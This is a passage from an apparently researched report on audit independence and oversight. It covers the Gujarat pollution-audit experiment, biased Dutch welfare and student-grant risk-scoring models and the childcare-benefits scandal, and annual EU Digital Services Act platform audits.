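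Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have switched on their filters for the day. That could explain part of the difference between audits and backchecks in the ordinary system, but it would not obviously explain why so many readings were just under the limit. Plants in the reformed system also knew the dates, yet the difference was much smaller there.

Across all pollutants in the ordinary system, the backchecks found 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. Emissions vary from day to day, so two honest teams can disagree about one plant, but these differences should roughly cancel out over many plants. Under the reform, the excess fell by about 80%, to about five points. Auditors reported much more truthfully, though the table shows that some false reporting continued.

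Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the reform. The improvement therefore did not come just from attracting more honest firms. The regulator had certified all the firms working in both systems, which suggests that accreditation alone does not ensure honest audits.

The reform did not noticeably affect whether plants filed an audit. Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed nothing. Some had closed or said the rules did not cover them, and there are signs that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system avoided filing. As with null compliance in New York, making auditors more honest does not help when no audit is filed.

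### Pollution fell at the dirtiest plants

When the researchers measured emissions again about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%.

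The average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They consider the extreme readings genuine because those plants had records of violations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain why the rise was so small. It warned plants of closure or cut off their power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. An accurate report therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to penalties, and they were the ones that cleaned up. New York's hiring law attaches no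 penalty to a low impact ratio, so more honest audits there might change employers' behaviour less.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Choice, payment, rechecks or bonus

On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence, the reform moved auditors from 2 to 3. But the reform also added backchecks and later a bonus, and the sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment cannot show that changing who chooses and pays the auditor is enough. Raji and colleagues summarise it as showing that audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool, which leaves out much of the treatment.

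The evidence on the individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports in the ordinary system stayed roughly flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate. But every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at the same time, so another change that year could have caused the rise.

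There is also tentative evidence that backchecks improved reporting. When the colleges began to visit plants in the ordinary system, audit firms reported more accurately in that system if one of their clients had recently been backchecked, presumably because they realised that somebody might check their reports.

Higher pay probably did little by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who began to take real measurements would spend 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the reform paid 21,000 more than the ordinary system. Unless it feared being caught, the average auditor therefore had a financial incentive to keep the extra pay and continue inventing readings.

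The parts also depend on one another, so one part alone can't be expected to produce the 80% reduction. A fixed fee does not stop a plant from choosing an auditor known to be lenient. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and without backchecks a plant can still bribe whichever auditor it gets.

### Evidence from finance and other audit markets

Raji and colleagues review studies of other markets, most of which also suggest that inspectors are more lenient when the people they inspect choose them. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that fails their car. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence on payment from a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies'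 ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

The evidence on rotation, or replacing the auditor after a set period, is mixed. One analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before, which favours rotation. American law requires accounting firms to rotate the partner who leads a company's audit. A study of this rule found few benefits overall, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a new partner took over, perhaps because the new partner noticed old errors.

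A new auditor also has to learn how the client works, which could take a long time at a large online platform. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year. Gujarat's ordinary system already capped an auditor's time with a plant at three years, yet false reports were common. This makes sense because a plant that has to replace a lenient auditor can choose another lenient one. An online platform that changes auditors can do the same, and a later section discusses a platform that changed auditors.

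Supervision of auditors looks more promising. The energy company Enron had paid its auditor for consulting as well as auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, who typically audited foreign companies. Clients still chose and paid these auditors, so inspection may help even if the payment system stays the same. However, nobody assigned the auditors to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

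Not every study finds that commercial ties corrupt auditors. One study found that the prospect of selling other services could lower the quality of compulsory audits but did not affect independent expert reports for takeover targets. The economists also found some evidence that, even in Gujarat's ordinary market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

### More inspections achieved little

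The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat, on the regulator's own inspections. According to J-PAL, it covered 960 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned extra visits to 481 of them. These plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for a violation. But Duflo and colleagues reported in the working paper that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters and that compliance improved only slightly.

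The published version, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), explains this by which plants were visited. When inspectors chose where to go, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those the inspectors expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In the paper's simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

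This is consistent with the audit experiment. Assigning auditors at random stops a plant from picking a friendly one, but choosing at random which plants to inspect ignores what inspectors know about where the problems are. An agency that oversees hiring software could therefore assign auditors by lottery and still use complaints and earlier results to decide which employers to examine first.

### Gujarat after the experiment

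The regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, which supported the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed cost. J-PAL describes both changes but mentions no accuracy bonus in the statewide scheme. The scheme applies across the state, so there is no comparison group to show whether the experiment's results lasted.

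CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the country's national auditor, later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, including some on power stations and refineries. Air-pollution figures in the reports did not match those from the regulator's inspections or from continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated the total pollution the plant emitted into the air, and five of those totals were wrong. The regulator had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports.

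The chapter does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they may reflect measurements on different days rather than false reports. But the regulator could compare auditors' figures with other data and apparently seldom did. It was also short of staff, since the state had abolished 223 of its posts in 2018.

India has since adopted random assignment nationally, but its rules are unclear. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment but also lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among an auditor's tasks. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that they do not mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. According to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment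 Audit Designated Agency*, the ministry appointed the council in March 2026 to certify auditors. Application forms were still not available in late May.

### Can a second team recheck software?

The backchecks worked because everybody agreed on what to measure and the second team could take its own sample. New York's impact ratio meets only the first condition. A second auditor who receives the same spreadsheet from the employer will calculate the same ratio, even if the employer has deleted inconvenient records. A backcheck would need independent evidence, such as logs taken directly from the tool or results from fictitious applications.

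Software audits are easier to recheck than pollution audits in one respect. A factory's emissions change from week to week, but a software provider can keep an exact copy of the version the auditor tested. If a second team enters the same inputs and gets very different results, there are few innocent explanations. Rechecking requires the provider to preserve old versions, including those it replaces within days.

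Regulators could also look for clusters in published results, such as an unusual number of impact ratios just above 0.8. A cluster could mean that auditors had invented figures, or that vendors had adjusted their tools to clear that threshold. Somebody would have to repeat the measurements, as in Gujarat, to find out which.

Many other properties of software have no agreed measure, so two honest auditors may disagree about whether an explanation is clear or whether a platform has done enough to protect children. If their pay depended on agreement, each would have a reason to guess what the other would write. Raji and colleagues recommend narrower questions, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of housing law rather than whether it is biased. Answers to such questions are easier to check, but auditors may miss harms that no provision covers.

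Random assignment and independent payment do not depend on a physical measurement, so they should be easier to copy. But they need enough auditors. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms for several hundred fairly similar factories. Where only two or three firms can audit a complex system, random assignment reduces the auditee's choice, but the auditee can still build a relationship with all of them.

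## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands: many overseers, late detection

An ombudsman, the administrative courts, the data protection authority and parliament all had some say over how the Dutch tax administration handled childcare benefits, and the administration neither chose nor paid them. It still wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly during years when it used a self-learning model to score applications. Several of these bodies knew about part of the problem long before anyone ended it.

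The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry that questioned ministers and officials under oath, gives the most detailed account of who knew what. The risk model was outside the inquiry's remit, so the evidence on the software comes mostly from the data protection authority and Amnesty International.

### The risk model

The Dutch state helps parents pay for childcare and gives the most to those on the lowest incomes. For years the tax administration checked many claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. In 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect other benefits, and the administration began to check more applications before payment. A model trained on past correct and incorrect applications selected which ones to check, using several dozen indicators. Staff then examined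 the selected applications by hand and could demand more documents.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty found that this gave non-citizens higher risk scores, according to Dutch News (2021). The data protection authority judged this use of nationality discriminatory and found that it had lasted from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

The authority also found that the administration's database still held records of second nationalities for 1.4 million people in May 2018, although the administration should have deleted them in 2014 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The administration replied that it had removed all of this data by mid-2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

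### Harm that the model did not cause

Many parents fell into debt because the administration reclaimed so much, whatever had prompted the check. In an invented example, a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the state covers €9,000 and the parent must pay €1,000, but she pays only €800. If the allowance were based on the costs paid, she would be entitled to 90% of €9,800, or €8,820, and would owe €180. Under the administration's "all or nothing" approach, she would owe the full €9,000, although the childcare provider already had the money. A missing signature could also lead the administration to reclaim the full allowance.

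The law did not clearly require this. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised that the administration could reduce the allowance in proportion and called the strict reading only "arguable", but the administration chose it. However, the law lacked a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet had rejected one in 2004 because exceptions would disrupt mass processing.

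Staff refused an income-based payment plan to parents they thought had acted with malice or gross negligence. The parent in the example would then have had to find €375 a month for two years or risk losing her car or home. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019, and a later random check found it unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. A 2016 memo proposed applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal.

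A special fraud team also investigated childcare providers, and staff sometimes stopped payments to all of a suspected provider's clients. Managers assumed that 80% of these parents were in the wrong, but had no figures to support this. In a case known as CAF 11, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the provider, but the parents still lost their benefits.

If the administration had chosen applications to check at random, a parent with a missing signature would still have had to repay everything. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the shortfall, non-Dutch parents would still have faced discrimination through more checks and delays, but far fewer families would have been ruined. The model made things worse by exposing some people to the harsh repayment rule more often than others, though the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports calls the extent of the model's role unclear.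 An auditor who examined only the model might have found the citizenship indicator but missed the repayment rule, which caused most of the debt.

### What each body knew and could do

| Date | Body | What it knew or did | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | State Advocate | Advised that partial repayment was possible | Nothing |
| December 2012 | Council of State, the highest administrative court | Ruled on full repayment | Could have overturned it, but left it in place |
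| Late 2014 | Tax officials and two members of the government | Knew that full repayment could cause serious financial problems | Could have proposed a change in the law, but did not |
| March 2017 | Technical coordinator in the benefits department | Told managers of errors in CAF 11 and recommended compensation | Nothing; managers did not follow the advice |
| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | Found disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in CAF 11 | Could investigate and recommend, but not order |
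| 2019 | Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws | Asked questions that led officials to re-examine CAF 11 | Nothing directly |
| October 2019 | Council of State | Abandoned its earlier case law | Ended the legal basis for full repayment |
| July 2020 | Data protection authority | Found discriminatory use of nationality | Could impose fines |
| December 2020 | Parliamentary inquiry | Found that government, legislators and courts had all failed parents | Could demand documents and sworn testimony |

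The Ombudsman showed what the policy did to families, and the data protection authority established how the software used nationality. But the authority reported almost two years after the administration had apparently stopped using the citizenship indicator. The authority later fined the administration €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. In April 2022 it imposed another fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters (Dutch News (2022)). NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports that about a quarter of a million people were on that list, some perhaps because of one anonymous tip. Taxpayers pay such fines rather than the officials responsible.

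### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Some overseers failed because they had too little power. The Ombudsman recommended compensation for the CAF 11 parents in 2017, but the administration offered apologies to some of them and told them to apply for damages themselves. The Council of State's failure is harder to explain, because it could have ended full repayment but did not do so for almost seven years. The data protection authority's chairman called the Council's rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

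Each body also had reason to think that another was responsible for the decision. The administration asked the courts to confirm its strict reading, then treated their approval as proof that it had no choice. Tax officials believed that only a new law could soften the rule, but officials at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the law, did not want to change it. Administrators and courts agreed only because each relied on the other, and the inquiry concluded that they "effectively reinforced each other".

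Ministers and parliament both depended on the administration for information, so they had a shared blind spot of the kind described in the earlier calculation about layers. Less than a month after the Ombudsman's report, the responsible state secretary told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. Nobody had shown him the coordinator's memo from March, and parliament did not see all of it until late 2020. His successor assumed that CAF 11 was an isolated case, and nobody counted similar cases until 2019.

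More information might not have been enough, because politicians wanted a hard line. A second parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that members of parliament and the press had created hype about fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The press therefore added to the pressure for strict enforcement before it helped expose the results.

The government introduced proportionate repayment in December 2019 and had by then compensated 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents. It resigned over the affair in 2021.

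### Rotterdam: a warning, then a measurement

In 2017 Rotterdam began ranking its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine-learning model that the consultancy Accenture had helped build. Each year officials investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some had to produce bank statements, and others received home visits.

Rotterdam's own audit office, the Rekenkamer, warned in its April 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that the city had no complete list of them. It also warned that the welfare model might produce biased results, for example because it used low literacy as an indicator. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations and suspended the model in mid-2021.

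The Rekenkamer had identified a risk of bias. Lighthouse Reports measured it in 2023, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. The city gave Lighthouse's reporters the model and the source code but withheld the training data on privacy grounds, then accidentally included it in a file of charts.

The reporters first compared how often members of different groups scored in the top tenth. This comparison cannot show whether women, for example, score higher because of their gender or because they differ from men in other ways. So for a second test, the reporters made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and changed nothing else.

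The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men, and people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as fluent speakers. When the reporters combined several traits, it flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men. The reporters lacked the results of past investigations, so they could not tell whether the predictions were wrong or compare error rates. Some of their altered records may also have described people who are unlikely to exist.

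The city's own evaluation rated the model only 50% better than random selection, which suggests that its predictions were poor. About 21% of a random sample had broken some rule, deliberately or not, so a 50% improvement would mean that more than two thirds of investigations found nothing. Age influenced the score more than any other input, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample.

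Rotterdam confirmed that the model was biased and said its own tests had produced similar results. The city had changed the inputs four times before giving up. It had also written code to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but admitted that it had not used the code.

Amsterdam suspended the model two years before the reporters published, although the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits them with forcing the suspension. The timing suggests that the Rekenkamer's warning contributed to the decision, but the city attributes it to its own tests. The reporters added a public measurement that other cities could learn from. The Rekenkamer later examined the city's algorithms again and was much less critical, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

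### Student grants: bias in a simple set of rules

The agency DUO pays Dutch students a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it looked for students who claimed the larger grant while living with them. It calculated risk scores without machine learning. Students scored higher if they were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents' address. Staff started with the highest scores and decided whom to visit, usually skipping students in shared student houses.

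None of these criteria refers to ethnic origin. But the adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average, and students without a migrant background are over-represented in student houses. Both steps could therefore direct inspectors towards students with a migrant background.

In June 2023 news organisations reported that such students faced far more checks. The education minister immediately switched to random checks. His ministry then hired the consultancy PwC to investigate DUO and the ministry itself, which had helped design the system. PwC would score 2 on the independence scale described earlier, and it did not verify the information it received.

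PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) drew on 52 interviews and about 3,500 documents. It found no analysis justifying the criteria and no evaluation of whether the system worked. To measure bias, PwC adapted the four-fifths rule from American hiring law. Because a home visit, unlike a job offer, is a burden, PwC divided the majority's chance of selection by the minority's. If 3% of the majority and 5% of the minority went on to the next step, the ratio would be 0.6, below the threshold of 0.8.

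PwC had no data on students' own backgrounds, so it compared neighbourhoods with many and few residents of migrant background. The share of students from neighbourhoods with many such residents rose at each selection step, and the ratio at the desk review fell below 0.8. After a visit, these students were not disproportionately likely to lose the grant. Of the students selected for further investigation, 69% had done nothing wrong. That share hardly changed in eleven years, and DUO never revised its method in response.

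In February 2010, before the system started, officials knew that the proposed criteria mainly selected vocational students whose surnames did not sound Dutch. A handover document from early June 2010 mentioned that misuse seemed more common among minorities, but a version from later that month omitted this. In 2022 DUO told the minister that it saw no sign of selection by nationality but that an outsider should check, and nobody arranged this.

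After the news reports, DUO said it had never received a warning. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* found at least three, from two lawyers and a student. Formal complaints were a weak source of evidence here, as in New York. PwC found that only two objections in eleven years mentioned profiling.

The foundation Algorithm Audit later obtained figures on students' origins from Statistics Netherlands, which revealed a stronger bias than PwC could show, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), the minister apologised for indirect discrimination and reported on an evaluation of random samples from 2014 and 2017. It found that age and type of education did not adequately predict misuse,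 and that distance adequately predicted it only for some students. DUO could have used those samples to discover years earlier that its profile did not work.

In November 2024 the data protection authority concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory and unlawful, as Computable reports. The same month, the cabinet decided to reverse every fine and repayment that had resulted from the risk-based checks. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) also accepts that the state is liable for the damage. The state will offer €500 each to about 12,000 people who only had a home visit, and €2,000 each plus interest to about 10,000 who also had to pay a fine or return money. People in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead.

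The scheme should cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and run until 2030. Some students who did live at home will also receive money, because DUO obtained its evidence against them unlawfully. DUO will handle the claims itself, although former students doubt its objectivity. The minister argues that this is more efficient and that independent legal help will protect claimants.

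### Amsterdam: tested, piloted and dropped

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and sent those scoring above 0.56 to investigators. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates that had no veto, objected. The city removed some inputs in response, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

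Amsterdam then tested the model on applications from the previous year, and Lighthouse Reports later analysed the results. For privacy reasons, the city ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them only totals. The reporters had to trust the city to run the tests correctly, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

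| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests the reverse. The figures imply that, by the city's own labels, 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants merited investigation. When these shares differ, no adjustment can equalise every measure, so somebody has to choose which to equalise. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

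To reduce the gap, data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and did the opposite for the other cases. The gap almost disappeared in the test data. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned the city that correcting one kind of bias could leave others, such as bias against migrant women. The adjustment did widen the gap between full-time parents and others.

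Between June and August 2023 the city used the model on real applications, nearly 1,600 over the whole pilot. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the first test. It also led to more investigations than the caseworkers' method without being noticeably better at finding problems. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed, though some of the change may have been chance because there were so few applications.

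The project's manager wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, saying he could not have justified a biased algorithm. Unlike the Ombudsman in the benefits affair, he had the authority to act on the bad result he received, and he did so within months. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

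Caseworkers now review applicants again. In the city's own comparison, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. In its reply to the journalists, it confirmed that it had not tested for bias against parents. It also said it had long favoured trust over punishment, but that national law obliges municipalities to punish.

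### Audit offices, the register and the data protection authority

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national counterpart of Rotterdam's Rekenkamer, published a framework in 2021 to help auditors assess algorithms consistently. Its 2022 report, *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government*, covered algorithms of different types. The responsible state secretary promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings it found. The agencies it audits neither choose nor pay the court, which makes it more independent than Deloitte or PwC. But the court can only publish criticism and cannot order an agency to stop using an algorithm, and an audit of nine algorithms leaves most of the government's software unexamined.

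A public register could help auditors and journalists find the rest. The national Algorithm Register lists software that government bodies use or are developing, but the agencies describe their own systems. In its entry for Smart Check, the City of Amsterdam listed its bias analysis as an advantage of the new approach, but the pilot then produced a different bias. Checking an agency's description still requires access to the model and its results.

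Since 2023 the data protection authority has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms among Dutch regulators, which keep their own powers. This might help one regulator learn what another has noticed. The EU's AI Act also gives bodies that protect fundamental rights a right to access documents. Neither the coordination nor the Act gives an ombudsman or an audit office the power to switch a system off. In its annual report for 2023, the authority warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed", according to *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (Dutch News, 2024).

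By 2026 critics disagreed mainly about whether such profiling could continue at all. Algorithm Audit would allow it for welfare under strict conditions, while Amnesty opposes it. Researcher Hilde Weerts told Cursor, in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened. In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism recommended halting data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, NL Times reported. The government set up the commission, which has only an advisory role, partly in response to the benefits affair.

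## Large online platforms in the EU: annual audits, regulators and researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, whereas outsiders examined most of the Dutch welfare software only after agencies had used it for years. The requirement applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. Auditors must check compliance with dozens of obligations, including how a platform answers complaints and whether it has assessed how its recommendations affect elections.

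### The yearly cycle

A platform must first assess its own systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and minors. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. It must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks before launching it.

Next the platform hires an auditor, who is entitled to all relevant data and access to the platform's premises. The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends changes where the rating is not fully positive. The platform has a month to accept the recommendations or explain why it will not. Within three months of receiving the audit, it must publish the audit, its risk assessment and its reply to the recommendations. Because the platform chooses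 and pays the auditor, the arrangement scores 2 on the 0-to-3 scale of independence, the same as New York's.

Regulators can act without waiting for an audit. The European Commission can demand information from the largest platforms, investigate them and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Scientists and engineers at its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency help it examine recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that receives complaints and can pass them to the Commission. Ireland's coordinator has an especially large role because Meta, Google, TikTok and X all have their European headquarters there.

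Platforms must let researchers study information that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, when detailed rules took effect, researchers vetted by a national coordinator can also request internal data to study systemic risks.

Journalists generally have to wait until the platform publishes its documents. The Commission refused one journalist's request for X's first risk assessment, citing X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The Commission also argued that secrecy protected the purpose of the independent audit. The European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission's handling of the request was maladministration.

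### Who audited, and what they concluded

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which appeared in late 2024, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* EY carried out ten. Wikipedia hired Holistic AI instead, and X hired the consultancy FTI. Of the 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second round.

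The counts in the table come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG itself audits TikTok and other platforms, so it has an interest in how people see the audits.

| Round | Audit reports | Overall opinion negative | Negative conclusions on individual duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 16 | 11% |
| 2025 | 23 | 19 | 6% |

The overall opinion provides little information, because a single negative conclusion makes it negative. If a platform had a 6% chance of failing each of 60 duties, and the failures were independent, it would avoid a negative overall opinion in only about one in 40 audits.

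Some platforms did fix faults, but the fall from 11% to 6% may overstate the progress, because these percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The figure therefore also falls when an auditor who would have criticised a platform is replaced by one who reaches no conclusion, as happened at X.

Auditors were strictest about duties that are easy to check. In 2025, they gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people who report illegal content promptly what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. They gave 5% a negative conclusion on the duty to identify systemic risks properly, although another 45% received comments.

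Some of the 2026 reports had not appeared by 1 December, so no full count exists yet. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

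### No conclusion where the Commission is investigating

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that in 2024 EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. The Commission was investigating both platforms. EY explained that it could not be sure of its conclusions because the investigations might produce significant evidence it had not seen.

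This was a common policy. EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to an industry coalition, the European Contact Group, which in many cases advised auditors not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating. Albert suspects the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Because so few firms did the audits, this guidance left the audits of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress all without conclusions on duties under investigation.

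Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows auditors to skip duties under investigation, and he reads the Commission's audit rules as treating an investigation as a reason to test more. Accountants must consider whether important evidence is missing, but EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. An auditor could report what it found and add that the Commission might know more. FTI did roughly this at X, stating that its report did not prejudge any proceedings.

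The policy leaves one check instead of two on duties where a regulator already suspects a fault. In 2025, auditors reached no conclusion on measures against systemic risks for 17% of platforms, and no conclusion on researchers' access to public data for 24%.

### How auditors tested algorithms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked the same duties at four platforms in 2024. The study relied on the published versions of the audit reports, so confidential annexes may describe further tests.

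| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not confirm that the options had worked all year |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | Gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors |
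| Do not target advertising by sensitive data such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

These tests measure different things, so a better result for one platform does not mean that it complies better. KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence and also tended to reach harsher conclusions, giving TikTok negative ones where it said it could not verify something. EY gave YouTube positive conclusions on claims for which it published no supporting figures.

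None of the advertising checks rules out indirect targeting. An advertiser who cannot select "people with diabetes" may still reach many of them by selecting people interested in sugar-free recipes. To detect this, an auditor would have to examine who received the advertisements as well as what advertisers could select.

A simple test by an ordinary user can find faults that an inspection of settings misses. The Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this choice, so users had to make it repeatedly. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention this as a problem. EY also states in its reports that it gives no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte include similar statements, even though recommender systems are a main reason for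 the Act's rules on systemic risk.

Auditors also focused mostly on procedures when they assessed systemic risks. At AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, they recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs a risk assessment. According to Albert, they did not suggest that the platforms should have assessed any particular feature before launching it.

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users. In their example, automated accounts use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. Half pose as people aged 14 to 17 and half as people aged 18 to 25, and both groups have the same interests. If the platform does not profile minors, the younger accounts should see fewer advertisements that match their interests. Researchers can use such tests to observe what a platform does without relying on the company's explanations, which can be wrong. Earlier research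 found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

The proposed test has weaknesses. Solarova and colleagues would conclude that a platform profiles minors if the difference between the groups is not statistically significant, but a test with too few accounts could easily miss a real difference. A gaming advertisement beside a gaming video may also reflect the video rather than the viewer's profile. Simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing the results of such tests.

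### The sampling problem

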